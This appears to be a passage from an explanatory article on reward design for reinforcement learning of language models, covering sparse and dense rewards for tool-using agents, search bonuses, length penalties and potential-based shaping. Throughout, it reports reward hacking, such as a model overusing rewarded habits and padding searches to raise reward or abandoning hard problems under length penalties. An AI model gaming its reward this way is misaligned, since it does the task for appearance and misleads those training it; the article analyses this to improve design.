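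DeepSeek did use learned rewards and extra reward terms for its later model, R1. On general tasks such as writing, where no rule can check the answer, it used rewards learned from comparisons. It used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in one training stage, because longer training led to reward hacking. It also rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language, in proportion to the share of words in that language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the text easier to read. Using one language was an aim in itself, so the designers could choose to accept a small loss elsewhere.

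### Do long tasks with tools need more guidance?

A single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks grow longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, describes this reward as sparser and noisier per step. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether partial credit helps. The models planned trips by searching for flights, hotels and other details, and a plan succeeded only if it met every requirement, such as the budget. The demonstrations for initial training averaged about nine tool calls each.

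The densest reward gave credit for each requirement that the finished plan met. Another gave credit only for meeting all the requirements of one kind, and a third only for complete success. A fourth started with the densest reward and moved to the sparsest during training. None of them scored the individual tool calls. These were the success rates on 1,000 test requests:

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
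|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Each requirement | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Each kind of requirement | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Complete success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Dense at first, then sparse | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a purely sparse reward is suboptimal. The evidence for that is weak, because the sparse reward came within 3.3 percentage points of the best reward at every model size, and the standard error from the choice of test requests alone is about 1.5 points per result. Training on demonstrations first also helped the sparse reward work. Before that training, the models succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, so a reward for complete success would have given them almost nothing to learn from.

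The densest reward, which gives credit for each requirement, did worse outside travel planning. On seven question-answering benchmarks, it lowered the largest model's average from 41.9% before reinforcement learning to 36.7%. The sparse reward lowered it to 38.7%, while credit for each kind of requirement raised it to 42.9%. Training with a reward that works well for one task can therefore weaken a model's other skills.

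Scores for individual turns can help too. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds the average of several judgements of each turn to the outcome reward, and reports that this helped on long tasks. But in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model learning to edit videos was also rewarded, at a fixed weight, for habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting. After 30 updates, its scores for these habits kept rising while its outcome reward fell. The paper suggests that the model overused the habits and ran out of turns for the editing itself. On all but one type of task, it did worse than a model trained on outcomes alone.

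Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mostly solved this. The average score across three types of task was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcomes alone, so the step scores no longer did harm but added very little.

### Bonuses for using tools

*LexiHorizon* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by searching for information. To encourage thorough searching without paying for searches that lead nowhere, it makes the bonus depend on the reward for the answer:

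$$R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005\,N,\ 0.15) \times R_{\text{answer}}$$

N is the number of tool calls, and a fully correct answer is worth 0.9. A wrong answer that gets no answer reward earns no bonus, however many searches the model makes. The bonus stops growing after 30 calls.

This removes the incentive to search instead of answering, but a model can still increase its reward by searching more than it needs to. A model that finds the right answer after three calls earns about 0.91 if it replies immediately and about 1.04 if it makes another 27 calls first. A separate penalty for repetitive behaviour may discourage the most obvious padding, and the cap limits the rest.

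*SearchArt* (2026) instead uses a term that discourages long chains of searches. Either term will be wrong for some questions, because the right number of searches depends on what the model already knows and what it finds.

### Penalties for long answers

The purpose of a length penalty is to save the time and computing power that each token takes. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common form, in which a correct answer of L tokens earns 1 − cL and a wrong answer earns 0. It reports that simply combining a length penalty with the reward for correctness often makes performance worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem.

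DeepSeek-R1, whose rewards included no length penalty, used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, minus a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens, and a wrong answer earns 0. If 18,000 tokens of reasoning give a 30% chance of success, the expected reward is 0.3 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.19. A quick guess with a 20% chance of success earns almost 0.20 on average, so the model should guess, even though reasoning is 50% more likely to produce a correct answer. If the penalty also applied to wrong answers, the expected reward for reasoning would be 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06, and the model would do better to give up immediately, like a robot that crashes to escape its step penalties.

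In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters could cut its reasoning by 90% on simple maths problems and still answer correctly. The paper also warns that accuracy collapses once answers become too short for the model's ability. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a system that limits the reward for brevity to prevent a "length collapse" early in training. These reports concern answers that are too short in general, so they are weaker evidence that models learn to abandon hard problems in particular, though the arithmetic of the reward favours doing so.

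Several designs therefore relax the penalty on hard problems. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) estimates difficulty from how often the model solves a problem during training. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalizes only answers that come close to the length limit, and multiplies the penalty for correct answers by a power of the success rate. With a power of 1, a correct answer to a problem that the model solves 10% of the time receives a tenth of the usual penalty. Wrong answers get a fixed fraction of the penalty at every difficulty. Most attempts at a hard problem are wrong, so their penalty is small only if the designer sets that fraction low. An answer that reaches the limit always gets the full penalty, which discourages the model from writing until it is cut off.

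*Learning When to Stop* (2025) centred the length penalty on zero among the correct answers to each question, so that the group as a whole could gain only by becoming more accurate. The model could still become briefer at the cost of accuracy, probably because shorter correct answers still scored above longer ones, so each update favoured brevity and the lost accuracy showed up only later.

### Can step scores take the potential-based form?

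Potential-based shaping would remove the reward for padding, because the scores cancel over the whole answer. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that the usual guarantee, that shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, also holds for agents that act over several turns if the potential is zero at the end. It also shows that the potential can depend on the whole history so far.

Suppose the potential is the estimated chance of solving the problem, which starts at 0.3. Without discounting, a step that raises it from 0.3 to 0.5 earns +0.2, but the shaping rewards for any complete answer still add up to −0.3.

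That is a problem for algorithms that compare only whole answers, as DeepSeek's did. If the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every answer, they have no effect. They can speed up learning only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for the quality of reasoning as its potential. The shaping rewards add up to the score of the finished response, so the potential isn't zero at the end. That total is an ordinary bonus that the model can influence, although the paper presents the method as potential-based. If a correct answer earns 1, an approach that is right 50% of the time with a bonus of 0.3 has a higher expected reward (0.8) than one that is right 60% of the time with a bonus of 0.1 (0.7).

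Other attempts differ in how they estimate the potential. *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a distance to the goal from the model's internal activity. *SHAPE* (2026) measures how much each part of the reasoning raises the potential, but uses a discount that changes with length. The standard guarantee would apply to *SHAPE* only if the return used the same discount.

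Some evidence suggests that rewarding the change in the chance of success works better than rewarding outcomes alone. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) reports that Setlur and colleagues scored each step by how much it improved a second model's chance of reaching a correct answer from there. Their method was 8% more accurate than outcome-based training and used computing power and samples five to six times as efficiently. A step that only restates the plan should earn almost nothing under this score, because it barely changes the chance of success.
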